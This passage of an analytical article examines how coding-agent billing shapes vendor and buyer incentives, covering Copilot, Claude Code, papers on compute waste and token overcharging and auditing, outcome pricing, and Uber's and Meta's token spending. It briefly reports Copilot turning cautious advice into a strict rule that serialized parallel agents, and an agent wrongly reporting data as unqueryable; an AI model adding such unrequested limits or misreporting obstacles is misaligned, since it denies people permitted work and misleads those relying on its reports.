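If the four effects were independent, together they would cut credit use by about 13%, though GitHub cautions that they may not add up this way. GitHub detected no material decline in the quality measures it tracked. A defect that takes months to appear would probably not show up in such a test.

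Some attempts to save tokens had the opposite effect. GitHub tried a tool that shortens the output of commands before the agent reads it. When the tool removed something important, the agent reopened the original or ran the command again, so the average task used more tokens and took longer. In another trial, Copilot shortened its own instructions and turned cautious advice about parallel work into a strict rule. Some agents that could have worked at the same time then ran one after another. GitHub's offline tests had missed this because none covered that behaviour.

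Copilot's new plans charge a flat fee up to the allowance and charge for use above it, so these savings were not necessarily against GitHub's interests. Suppose one Pro subscriber uses $8 of credits a month and another uses $25. The first pays $10 however many tokens the agent saves, so GitHub keeps the savings in computing costs. The second pays $10 for the plan, which includes $15 of credits, and another $10 for the use beyond that. A 13% saving would cut the extra charge to $6.75.

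### The opposite fault of a flat fee

With a flat fee, every token costs the vendor money, so the vendor can gain by having the agent do less. Suppose an attempt costs the vendor $1.20 in computing and succeeds 80% of the time. If cutting the agent's reasoning reduces the cost to $0.60 and the success rate to 50%, the vendor's average cost per accepted change falls from $1.20 ÷ 0.8 = $1.50 to $0.60 ÷ 0.5 = $1.20. The customer pays the same fee but has to review an average of two attempts per accepted change instead of 1.25.

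A flat fee makes the vendor pay for repeated attempts. If the success rate in this example fell below 40%, the additional attempts would cost the vendor more than it saved by spending less on each attempt. But this doesn't restrain the vendor when customers give up after a failure or usage limits stop them from trying again.

Copilot's old request system had some of both faults. GitHub saved money when an agent finished a request quickly, and an incomplete answer could lead the user to use another request on the same problem.

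### Claude Code's lower default effort

In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Code suspected the company of making the tool do less work for the same fee. Many of them pay for a subscription with usage limits. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes complaints that Claude was ignoring instructions, taking shortcuts and making more mistakes. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, apparently wrote the best-known analysis. It found that Claude used to read several files before making a change, but had started editing with less preparation. Users and competitors speculated that Anthropic was short of computing capacity, but the company denied degrading its models to cope with demand.

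Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes:

| Introduced | Change | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 7 April |
| 26 March | Clear old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, with a bug that kept clearing it at every later turn | 10 April |
| 16 April | Tell Claude to keep its messages short | 20 April |

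Anthropic says it lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium mainly because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. It also says that users had complained about token use, and that medium effort helped them get more from their usage limits. In its own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Users could raise the setting, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the option easier to see.

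A flat fee would encourage lower effort, although how much Anthropic saved would depend on the customer. Subscribers who always reach their usage limits would use the same number of tokens on more tasks, so Anthropic would save little on them. It would save more on subscribers who stay below their limits.

The bug does not fit the theory that Anthropic was trying to save computing power. It removed old reasoning at every turn, which made requests miss the cache, so Anthropic had to reprocess text it could otherwise have reused. Anthropic thinks this is also why some users reached their limits sooner than expected. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and it got past several human and automated reviews and the company's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 later found it when given all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

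The message-length instruction would also save tokens. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a decline, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

These explanations come from the company under suspicion, and they may not account for every complaint. Laurenzo dated the decline from late February into early March, so it may have begun before the first of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had started hiding part of Claude's reasoning without reducing it. A Microsoft researcher also reported careless work with effort set to maximum. A lower default cannot explain that, but the caching bug could if the researcher had returned to idle sessions.

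### Settings under the vendor's control

A vendor can change how many tokens a task uses, or what they cost, without changing its listed prices. The direction that pays depends on the plan:

| What the vendor controls | To earn more under token billing | To save under a flat fee |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort | Raise it | Lower it |
| Context | Have the agent read and keep more | Have it read and keep less |
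| Caching | Reuse less text at the discounted price | Reuse more text |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Split the same text into more tokens | Split it into fewer |
| Model routing, the choice of model for each task | Choose more expensive models | Choose cheaper models |

These are only the direct effects. Poor results can drive customers away under either plan, and a cache miss brings in more revenue but also requires more computing. Some changes that use more tokens are worth the money. For example, an agent that reads more of a codebase may avoid breaking it.

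On 28 September, GitHub raised the default effort of Copilot's code review from "Lite" to "Balanced" for customers who had not chosen a level. This probably uses more credits, which benefits GitHub under token billing, but it may also catch more mistakes. GitHub gave a month's notice, and customers could keep "Lite" by selecting it.

Other GitHub policies reduce customers' bills. GitHub's *Preparing for your move to usage-based billing* recommends lighter models for routine tasks, and subscribers on paid plans get 10% off model costs when they let Copilot choose the model. The discount also gives GitHub control over that choice, and a customer who sees only one model's result cannot easily tell whether another would have done the job for less.

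Anthropic's record is mixed too. It lowered the default effort, then restored it and chose an even higher default for Opus 4.7. Neither company's changes establish a motive, because speed, quality or cost to the user could plausibly explain each one. Better evidence would come from a vendor that sells the same agent by subscription and by the token. If subscribers got less effort than they would choose, and customers who paid by the token got more than they would choose, the billing plan would be the most likely reason.

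## A market model of providers who charge for computation

A provider that charges by the token and sets an agent's default effort can earn more by having the agent reason for longer. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that providers may use more computation than is worthwhile, even though competition should limit this by letting customers move to a provider that wastes less. The paper is about test-time compute, the computation a model uses to produce an answer, including reasoning the user may not see.

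### Two providers and one customer

Each provider in the model chooses how much computation to spend on a given kind of task. The model measures everything in dollars:

user value = quality − price

provider profit = market share × (price − cost)

welfare = quality − cost

Quality is what the answer is worth to the user, and cost is what the provider spends to generate it. Welfare is the user's value net of the price, plus the provider's profit. The price cancels out because it only moves money from the user to the provider.

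In the paper's example, two providers each have a low and a high mode. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, and both providers charge 25% more than their costs. The table rounds amounts to the nearest cent.

| Provider and mode | Accuracy | Quality | Cost | Price | User value | Profit if chosen | Welfare if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, low | 70% | $1.40 | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
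| First, high | 90% | $1.80 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Second, low | 50% | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 | $0.50 |
| Second, high | 95% | $1.90 | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

Even in high mode, the first provider offers the user more ($0.55) than the second provider can in either mode. It wins the customer either way, so it picks high mode and earns $0.25 instead of $0.06. High mode costs $0.75 more to run, but the user values the extra 20 points of accuracy at only $0.40. Welfare therefore falls by $0.35, from $1.15 to $0.80. The user loses about $0.54 and the provider gains about $0.19.

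A stronger rival would prevent this. If the second provider's low mode cost $0.30 instead of $0.50, it would offer the user about $0.63. The first provider would then lose the customer if it used high mode, so it would have to use low mode.

Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that such a market reaches an equilibrium, a state in which no provider can earn more by changing only its own level of computation. If users always choose the best value, the provider able to offer the most value serves all of them. It uses as much computation as it can while still offering more value than any rival could. The amount of waste therefore depends on how much more value it is able to offer than its closest rival. This still holds if users usually, but not always, choose the better offer.

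### Where the 19% comes from

To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers simulated a market of nine providers, each running a different small model from the Llama or Qwen family. A provider could use more computation by generating up to 64 candidate answers to a question and returning the one that a separate model scored highest. The questions covered school and competition mathematics, science and common misconceptions. Prices came from real hosting services.

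On school mathematics, the best achievable welfare was 1.19 times the welfare at equilibrium. The paper's introduction reports this as 19% inefficiency, meaning the market lost 16% of the welfare it could have produced (1 − 1/1.19). In a market of three reasoning models, the inefficiency was only about 0.6%.

The 19% also depends on the low value of each answer. According to the paper, users valued each percentage point of accuracy at $0.008, but its results make sense only if $0.008 is the value of a fully correct answer. Users paid about $0.0012 per answer at equilibrium, almost a fifth of what the answer was worth to them. A correct change to a company's software may be worth hundreds of times what its tokens cost. Doubling the computation would then waste only a small share of the value but double the vendor's revenue.

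### How well the model fits coding agents

None of the simulated tasks involved code, so the model's relevance to coding agents depends on whether its assumptions hold for them. It assumes that profit per task rises with computation. This is true of a vendor that has spare computing capacity and sells every token for more than it costs, but under a flat fee, profit falls as computation rises. The model also assumes that the provider sets the effort. Customers of coding agents can often change it, though most Claude Code users kept the default.

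The model also assumes, less realistically, that providers can change their effort but not their prices per token. In the example, the first provider could stay in low mode and charge $0.85. The user would still get $1.40 − $0.85 = $0.55 of value, the same as in high mode, while the provider would earn $0.60 instead of $0.25. Wasting computation is an expensive way to take money from a customer, because the provider has to pay for the computation. A provider would do it only if it would lose more business by raising its listed price than by using more tokens. That could happen if customers compare prices per token, which are easy to find, more closely than each agent's token use, which varies from run to run.

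The model also assumes that more computation never makes an answer worse. It therefore predicts that customers will pay too much for good answers, but gives no reason to expect bad code. For example, the first provider's customer overpays but gets 90% accuracy instead of 70%. Tasks in the model are independent, so no provider can profit later from repairing its own mistakes. Examining the suspicion that vendors gain from technical debt requires a different model, in which customers cannot see some defects when they choose a vendor.

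SlopCodeBench gives some idea of what extra effort buys in coding. Raising GPT-6 Astra from medium to extra-high effort added $2.54 to the cost of each checkpoint and 1.5 percentage points to the share of checkpoints solved. If a solved checkpoint were the only benefit, the customer would have to value one at

$2.54 ÷ 0.015 ≈ $169

to justify the expense. That figure is very rough, since 1.5 points is only three checkpoints, and it ignores the cleaner code that came with higher effort. The other two models solved slightly fewer checkpoints at the higher setting, which suggests that the assumption about quality may not always hold for code.

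### Counting the same text as more tokens

A dishonest vendor could also charge for tokens that its model never produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model's vocabulary contains long and short pieces of text, so the same word can be split in several ways. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the vendor could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer would pay twice as much for the same word and could not see how the model produced it.

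Competition could make this more tempting. A vendor could advertise half its rival's price per token, report twice as many tokens and earn the same amount per answer, while attracting customers who compare only advertised prices.

One safeguard would be to make vendors disclose the probability their model gave to each token. Many false splits would then look suspicious, because the model would almost never have produced them. The researchers prove that finding the longest believable split is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case, but a vendor can overcharge without finding the longest one. Using a simple method that splits a few tokens and checks whether the result is believable, a simulated vendor could overcharge by up to 11.2% on one small Llama model. Under stricter limits on which tokens the model could choose, the figure fell to 0.28%. These results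 came from the fairly random settings that people use for creative writing, and the gains may be smaller for code. A vendor that discloses nothing can report far more tokens, because it doesn't have to make the split believable.

For a coding agent, the overcharge would apply only to the tokens it writes. In the 20-turn session priced earlier, output accounted for $0.15 of the $0.49 bill with caching, so an 11.2% overcharge on output would add less than two cents.

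Charging by the character would remove the reason to misreport. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that when a bill is the sum of separate charges for each token, the vendor has a reason to misreport unless each token's charge is the sum of fixed prices for its characters. At an average of four characters per token, $15 per million tokens is equivalent to $3.75 per million characters. "Damascus" would cost $0.00003 however the vendor splits it. The vendor's costs would still depend on the number of tokens, so it would earn less on text with few characters per token, including much text in languages other than English.

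Charging by the character would not stop a vendor from making its model write more, because the vendor would still earn more from long, repetitive code than from a short function. It would also do little about reasoning that the customer cannot read, because the customer cannot count its characters.

### Auditing token counts

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes how an independent auditor could catch a vendor that misreports tokens. The auditor sends the vendor prompts. For each answer, it uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would normally use to write that text, then subtracts this estimate from the number the vendor reported. One large difference is weak evidence of misreporting, because models sometimes split words in unusual ways, so the auditor combines the evidence from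 many answers.

It does this with a score that starts at 1. After each answer, the auditor multiplies the score by

1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens),

where λ controls how strongly one answer affects the score. An honest vendor's differences average zero, so its score has no tendency to rise. The auditor accuses a vendor if the score passes 20, and the chance that an honest vendor's score ever does so is at most 1 in 20.

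For one Llama model, the researchers set λ to 0.07. If the vendor added exactly one token to every answer, with no random variation, each answer would multiply the score by 1.07, and the score would pass 20 after 45 answers. With three extra tokens per answer, it would take 16 answers. In the simulations, where the differences varied, the auditor detected misreporting after fewer than about 70 answers and never accused an honest vendor.

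The auditor needs access to the model's probabilities. Anyone can get these for a model whose weights are public, but the vendor of a private model would have to cooperate or a regulator would have to compel it. The audit also checks only whether the token count fits the text, so it would not detect an agent that reasoned for longer than necessary.

All of this research shows what vendors could do and why it might pay. The providers in the experiments are simulated, and none of the three papers accuses a real vendor of inflating its effort or its token counts. Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that contracts and reputation may not deter cheating. They point to industries where both failed to do so, such as carmakers that falsified emissions data, and add that many smaller AI providers have less reputation to lose. These are reasons to check bills, but not evidence that any particular bill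 is wrong.

### An auction for each kind of task

To remove the reward for excess effort, Artola Velasco and colleagues propose a reverse second-price auction, in which sellers compete for a buyer. A customer submits some sample tasks, and each provider bids a quality and a price. A platform gives the work to the provider that offers the most value, meaning quality minus price. The customer then pays an amount that leaves it with the value the runner-up offered:

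payment = winner's quality − runner-up's value.

The price a provider bids affects whether it wins but not how much it receives if it wins. Each provider therefore does best by bidding its true cost and choosing the level of computation at which quality exceeds cost by the most.

In the two-provider example, both would bid their low modes. The first provider would offer $1.40 − $0.25 = $1.15 of value and the second $1.00 − $0.50 = $0.50. The first would win and receive $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90, for a profit of $0.65. If it used high mode instead, its payment would rise by $0.40, the extra value of the better answer, but its costs would rise by $0.75, so it has no reason to waste computation. Welfare returns to $1.15.

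Because the runner-up is weak, the customer ends up with $0.50 of value, slightly less than the $0.55 it got from the wasteful provider in the ordinary market. The results also depended on competition in the simulations. With nine providers, the auction raised users' value by 29% and cut providers' profits by 28%. With three reasoning models, users gained only 2.8%, while providers' profits tripled.

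An auction also needs a trustworthy measure of quality. The researchers suggest that the platform check some of the winner's work and base the payment on the quality it finds. They name coding as a field where automatic checks make this practical. But the proof requires those checks to be right on average, and Yao and colleagues found that tests of code often miss mistakes. A platform that relied on weak tests would overpay for code with hidden defects and might choose the wrong provider.

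Companies may have practical objections as well. They would have to show sample tasks from private codebases to every bidder, and the bidders could collude.

### Payment by result

A simpler contract would charge the customer only when the AI succeeds, so the vendor would pay for failed attempts and unnecessary tokens. Vendors of customer support software already do this. Zendesk charges about $1.50 to $2 for each request its AI resolves, according to The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*. OpenAI has begun to let some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, which also uses customer support as its example.

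*Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. A vendor that charges this way risks losing money. Intercom, a customer support company, charged $0.99 for each resolved conversation when it expected to spend $1.21 on each.

Coding vendors have moved more cautiously. Stripe's *Pricing models for AI coding companies* lists five ways to charge for coding tools, including per developer and by usage, and none depends on whether the code works. Trends.vc's *Outcome-Based Pricing* cites Cosine as a coding company that charges a flat rate per task. This rewards Cosine for using fewer tokens, but customers may still pay for tasks that fail. The newsletter still lists Copilot's old price per request, so its other prices may be out of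 date.

Cognition's pricing for its agent Devin is closer to payment by result. In *AI should earn its keep*, Cognition promises that customers will get at least as much value from Devin as they spend on it. It automatically estimates how many hours a human engineer would have needed for each completed task and converts the hours into dollars at a standard rate. Near the end of an annual contract, it compares the total with what the customer has used. If the total falls short, the customer receives credits of up to $10 million.

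Customers still pay for usage under this guarantee, and Cognition's *The AI Productivity Guarantee* specifies free usage of the same product as compensation. Cognition also makes the estimate that determines whether it owes anything. Suppose a customer uses $100,000 of Devin in a year and gets work worth 800 hours, at an invented rate of $100 an hour. Cognition would owe $20,000 in credits, but if the estimate were 1,000 hours, it would owe nothing. A defect found after the comparison would not change the result.

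That delay is one reason payment by result suits customer support better than coding. Even in support, as The Pricing Conundrum points out, vendors and customers struggle to agree on what counts as a resolved request and how to prove it. With code, the proof may take months to appear. Half the defects in Foresight-SWE lasted at least 88 days, so a customer who withheld part of the payment for 90 days would still miss nearly half of them. By then, other people or agents may have changed the code, which makes it harder to decide who should pay.

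### What payment for passed tests leaves out

Test results are available immediately, so a contract could pay the vendor for each change that passes. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the danger of such contracts in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, when an employer can measure only some parts of a job and pays for those, workers put more effort into them and less into the rest. One of their examples is that teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking.

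The online shop's rating function has the same problem. Suppose the shop pays $3 for a function that passes its two tests, and the vendor can produce one for $0.50 of computation. For another $0.40, the agent would also round the average correctly, which the tests don't fully check, and ask what to do about products with no ratings, which the specification doesn't cover. The function passes both tests with or without this work, so the vendor earns nothing extra for it and its profit falls from $2.50 to $2.10. Raising the payment to $5 would not help, because the extra work would still reduce the vendor's profit by $0.40.

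The problem is worse when work on the unmeasured part lowers the measured result, as it sometimes did in Foresight-SWE. Suppose a vendor received $10 for each task on which GPT-5.6 Sol passed the stated tests. Without extra instructions, the model passed on 84.4% of tasks, which would earn the vendor an average of $8.44 per task. With self-review, the model avoided more of the later defects but passed the stated tests on only 69.8% of tasks. The vendor would then earn an average of $6.98 per task, $1.46 less, and would also have to pay for the review. With the proactive prompt, the vendor would lose 19 cents per task in payments, and the share of tasks on which the model also avoided the later defect rose from 18.4% to 31.6%. A customer might be willing to pay more than 19 cents per task for that improvement, but this contract doesn't let the vendor charge for it.

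Better tests would narrow the gap, and so would paying for changes only when a maintainer accepts them. But reviewers also miss defects, and customers would then have a reason to reject good work or argue over it.

Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed payment can be better than one tied to measured results, even when the measurements are accurate. This works only if the worker has another reason to do the unmeasured part of the job well, such as professional pride. For a vendor, that reason would have to be its reputation or the hope of keeping the customer. A flat fee would still leave the vendor paying for any extra checks. Token billing covers their cost, so it does not discourage an agent from looking for problems that no test would reveal. But the customer pays just as much for checks that find nothing, and has to decide how many are worth buying.

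## Token budgets and leaderboards at Uber and Meta

In early 2026, managers at several large companies let their staff decide how many tokens to buy and encouraged them to use plenty. Uber had spent its annual AI budget by April. At Meta, employees competed to use the most tokens, and some ran agents for hours just to move up a leaderboard.

### Uber's budget

Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, revealed the overspending in The Information's *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* (2026), saying that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". The main cause was the rapid spread of coding tools, especially Claude Code. Uber had urged employees to use these tools as much as possible and ranked the employees on internal leaderboards.

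According to InfoQ (2026), 92% of Uber's engineers used agents every month, and AI-related costs had risen sixfold since 2024. Estimates of how much code the agents wrote vary with what Uber counted. In May, its chief executive said autonomous agents built about 10% of committed code. In July, InfoQ reported that agents wrote 31% of new code, and by August Uber attributed more than 70% of its pull requests to them.

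Uber's managers could not say what customers had gained. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) describes a podcast interview in which Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, said it was very hard to connect such statistics with, for example, 25% more useful features. "That link is not there yet," he said.

Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool, as Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported in June. An engineer who reached the limit in Claude Code could switch to Cursor, and employees could exceed the limit with permission. Willison calculates that using two tools to the limit would cost $36,000 a year per engineer, about 11% of the median pay package for an Uber software engineer in the United States.

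### How Uber steadied the bill

By August, weekly requests to agents had grown 9.4-fold since February, but total spending had been fairly stable since April. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, breaks the bill into six factors:

spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token.

Uber wanted the first two factors to grow, so its engineers worked on the others. They chose cheaper models for routine work, set the default effort to medium and shortened any conversation that reached 400,000 tokens. They also stopped loading every tool's description into every session. When more than 100 tools were installed, their descriptions took up 50,000 to 70,000 tokens before an engineer typed anything.

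Adding 60,000 tokens of tool descriptions to the 20-turn session priced earlier would more than double its cost with caching, from $0.49 to $1.06, even if the agent never used any of the tools. Storing the descriptions once would cost about $0.23, and rereading them at the other 19 turns would cost about $0.34.

Agents also spent most of their turns looking for information. In one example, an agent with a searchable map of Uber's code and data found the right table in 38 seconds. Without the map, the same model searched for 20 minutes and wrongly concluded that the data could not be queried. Uber chose to publish this single example, but it fits the earlier evidence that agents cost less when they can find what they need.

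For one model that Uber tracked throughout, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak. At that lower cost, the same spending covers about 52% more requests (1 ÷ 0.66). If requests grew faster than that after April, cheaper models must have made up the difference. Part of the 34% may reflect a change in the work, since automated agents were making a growing share of the requests and their requests may be smaller.

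Naga said Uber had achieved this without restricting access, according to *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the caps. By August, Uber had moved to a single allowance across all the tools engineers use interactively. Engineers got warnings at 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending and needed a manager's approval to spend more. Medisetty adds that the quality of the output held steady or improved, but gives no revert rates or defect counts to support this.

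### Meta's leaderboard

The leaderboard at Meta, called "Claudeonomics", was one employee's own project. It tracked more than 85,000 colleagues, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports total usage of over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, including 281 billion by the top user.

Munis estimates that this user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. That is probably too high, because $5 is the price of new input and agents mostly reread cached text. If the user's mix of tokens matched that of Bun's port to Rust, the average price would be about $1.05 per million, and the user's total about $300,000. At that price, all 60 trillion tokens would cost about $63 million a month, or roughly $740 per employee. Meta may have paid less, through discounts or cheaper models.

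Some of this use had no purpose beyond the ranking. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* describes employees who left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Shopifreaks' *Meta's Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026), a weaker source, repeats reports that some employees told agents to make meaningless code changes. The number of people who did this is unknown, so we can't tell how much of the 60 trillion tokens went to useful work.

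The leaderboard closed two days after The Information reported on it. The notice that replaced it gave the leak of its data as the reason, not the waste, and Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked. But Meta's managers had helped create the pressure. They had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said "Keep doing it. No limit" when describing an engineer who spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and got five to ten times as much done.

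Meta soon changed its position. The State of AI reports that Bosworth told staff in an April memo that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of it. In June, another memo warned that internal use would cost billions of dollars in 2026. The Decoder reports that teams could not see or control their own consumption, and that Meta planned to introduce token budgets in 2027.

### Rewards for using tokens

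A token leaderboard credits employees for the tokens they use, while the employer pays for those tokens and colleagues may have to maintain the code. Suppose two developers at the online shop each ask an agent for the rating function. The first decides beforehand how to treat unrated products and needs one 20-turn session, which uses 590,000 tokens. The second accepts a rating of 0 for those products and later needs five more sessions of the same size to trace and repair the damage. The second developer uses six times as many tokens, at the shop's expense, and ranks higher. If a colleague does the repair instead, the colleague gets credit for those tokens, and preventing the defect still wouldn't improve anyone's rank.

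Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, even an informal one. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon told employees token use would not count in their performance reviews, but several feared that managers were watching it anyway. Amazon has since closed its own leaderboard. Employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated on it, one of them after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

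Other employers do formally assess how developers use AI. For *AI token spending out of control*, Orosz (2026) gathered accounts from 15 companies. An engineer at a financial technology company said that this year's performance reviews rated developers on how well they used AI, and that some were spending $500 a day on Claude Code. At another company, developers ran the highest effort setting on trivial tasks, and managers said the budget was not a concern for now.

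In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, an article for DORA, Conaway (2026) accepts that leaderboards can get reluctant developers to try the tools and can identify people with useful methods to teach. But Conaway thinks the harm outweighs these benefits, partly because developers rewarded for volume may accept poor code without proper review. This is plausible, but Conaway does not measure the effect, and none of these accounts compares the code of ranked and unranked teams.

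### Typical spending and Gartner's forecast

Most companies spend far less than these examples suggest. The AI Spend Index, which computer scientists at Stanford run as an independent project, collects figures from companies on their AI spending for software development. The median that The Next Web cited in April is now out of date, as the current figures in AI Spend Index's *Benchmark your AI spend per developer* show:

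| | April 2026 | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 140 | 352 |
| Median monthly spending per developer | $86 | $356 |
| 75th percentile | $195 | $2,015 |
| Highest | Over $28,000 | $66,635 |

The increase doesn't show how much any one company's spending grew, because more than half the companies are new to the index. Companies also volunteer their own figures, and the index accepts rough estimates. Other samples give different results. Larridin (2026), which sells software for tracking AI spending, reports a median of about $920 a month, but counts only engineers who shipped code and had a metered bill. Jellyfish's *How to Measure the True Cost of AI Coding Tools per Developer* cites a Gartner finding that about 6% of technology leaders spend more than $2,000 per developer, compared with about a quarter of companies in the index.

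The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. Gartner does not give the salary or current cost behind this forecast in its announcement. If the salary were a hypothetical $10,000 a month, spending would have to rise 28-fold from the index's median to match it, but only about fourfold from the index's mean of $2,570, which a few very heavy spenders pull up. The forecast is therefore much more plausible for heavy users than for a typical company.

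Gartner's reasons involve both vendors and buyers. It says vendors are moving to charging by use, and many do not explain clearly how they count tokens. It also expects them to raise prices. Buyers, it says, let agents run without controls and give them more context than they need. Uber's experience suggests that a company can quickly reduce these buyer habits once it works on them, which is a reason not to assume that the spring's growth will continue until 2028.

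### Cost per merged pull request

Some buyers now measure what they get for their tokens. One measure is cost per merged pull request, which is the total cost of AI-assisted development divided by the number of changes that pass review and are merged. An article in MIT Technology Review recommends it over cost per token, but Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026) notes that the computer company HPE produced the content, not the magazine's editorial staff. The article presents HPE as a success story for running AI models on a company's own computers, which is part of HPE's business. Companies can use the measure without running their own models, and Conaway, who has no stake in HPE's products, suggests something similar.

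The measure improves on counting tokens, because an agent left running overnight raises the cost without adding a merged change. But it can fall while the software gets worse. In this invented example, each defect costs $600 of developers' time to repair:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 100 | 200 |
| AI cost | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| **AI cost per merged pull request** | **$40** | **$30** |
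| Merged changes with a defect | 5 | 24 |
| Cost of repairs | $3,000 | $14,400 |
| **AI and repair cost per merged pull request** | **$70** | **$102** |

The headline figure falls by 25%, but the cost including repairs rises by 46%. Each repair is usually a merged pull request too, so counting repairs would lower the headline figure further. Developers can also lower it by splitting one change into several pull requests.

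*Cost per Merged PR* (Waselnuk, 2026) proposes a stricter version that adds review time and rework to the cost and counts only changes that survive for a set period. That period is difficult to choose. In data from Entelligence, which sells tools to software teams, half of the reverted pull requests were reverted within 5.2 days, and 90% within 25. A one-month period would therefore catch most reverts but miss defects that take longer to appear, like many of those in Foresight-SWE. To account for these, a company needs to trace each defect to the change that caused it and revise the figures for earlier months.

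In Entelligence's data, merged pull requests grew from 2,525 to 6,654 a week over 12 weeks, and reverted ones grew from 10 to 37. The revert rate rose from about 0.40% to 0.56%, which is still low, and weekly revert counts this small vary a good deal by chance.

Uber tracks the revert rate alongside cost per merged pull request for the agents it manages centrally. The revert rate would help identify some bad changes, but not whether the good ones were worth making. In a Microsoft study, coding agents raised the number of merged pull requests by 24%, which Larridin points out is not a 24% financial return. Answering Macdonald's question about useful features requires evidence from customers, such as whether they use what the engineers shipped.

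### Vendors' prices and buyers' targets

At Meta and Amazon, the buyers' own employees padded token use by running idle agents. They would have had the same reason to do so under a flat fee, since they did not pay the bill either way. The billing plan mattered mainly because a vendor that is paid by the token, as GitHub now is for Copilot, has little reason to limit them.

At Uber, most of the growth in spending came from more people using agents more often, which is not waste in itself. The avoidable part came from both Anthropic's default settings and Uber's own choices. Anthropic's cache keeps text for five minutes by default, and Uber's engineers often paused for longer, so the company paid to store the same text again. It could have chosen a one-hour cache from the start. Storing text for an hour costs twice the normal input price, compared with 1.25 times for five minutes, but it costs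 less overall after a single long pause. Storing the text once for an hour and reading it back costs 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 times the input price, while storing it twice for five minutes costs 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5 times. Uber also chose to install the 100 tools that added to the avoidable spending.

Vendors' pricing is more to blame for the unexpected costs than for the waste. Anthropic's move to charging by the token made costs harder to predict, according to The Information, and Uber set its 2026 budget without knowing how many tokens its engineers would use. But Uber was also rewarding them for using more. Its cost per request fell by about a third after it changed its own settings, although the listed price of the model it tracked was not cut.

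None of this shows how much of either company's bill went on technical debt. Uber's published measures cover cost per user, request, session, review and alert, but do not separate tokens used for new work from tokens used to repair code that agents wrote earlier.
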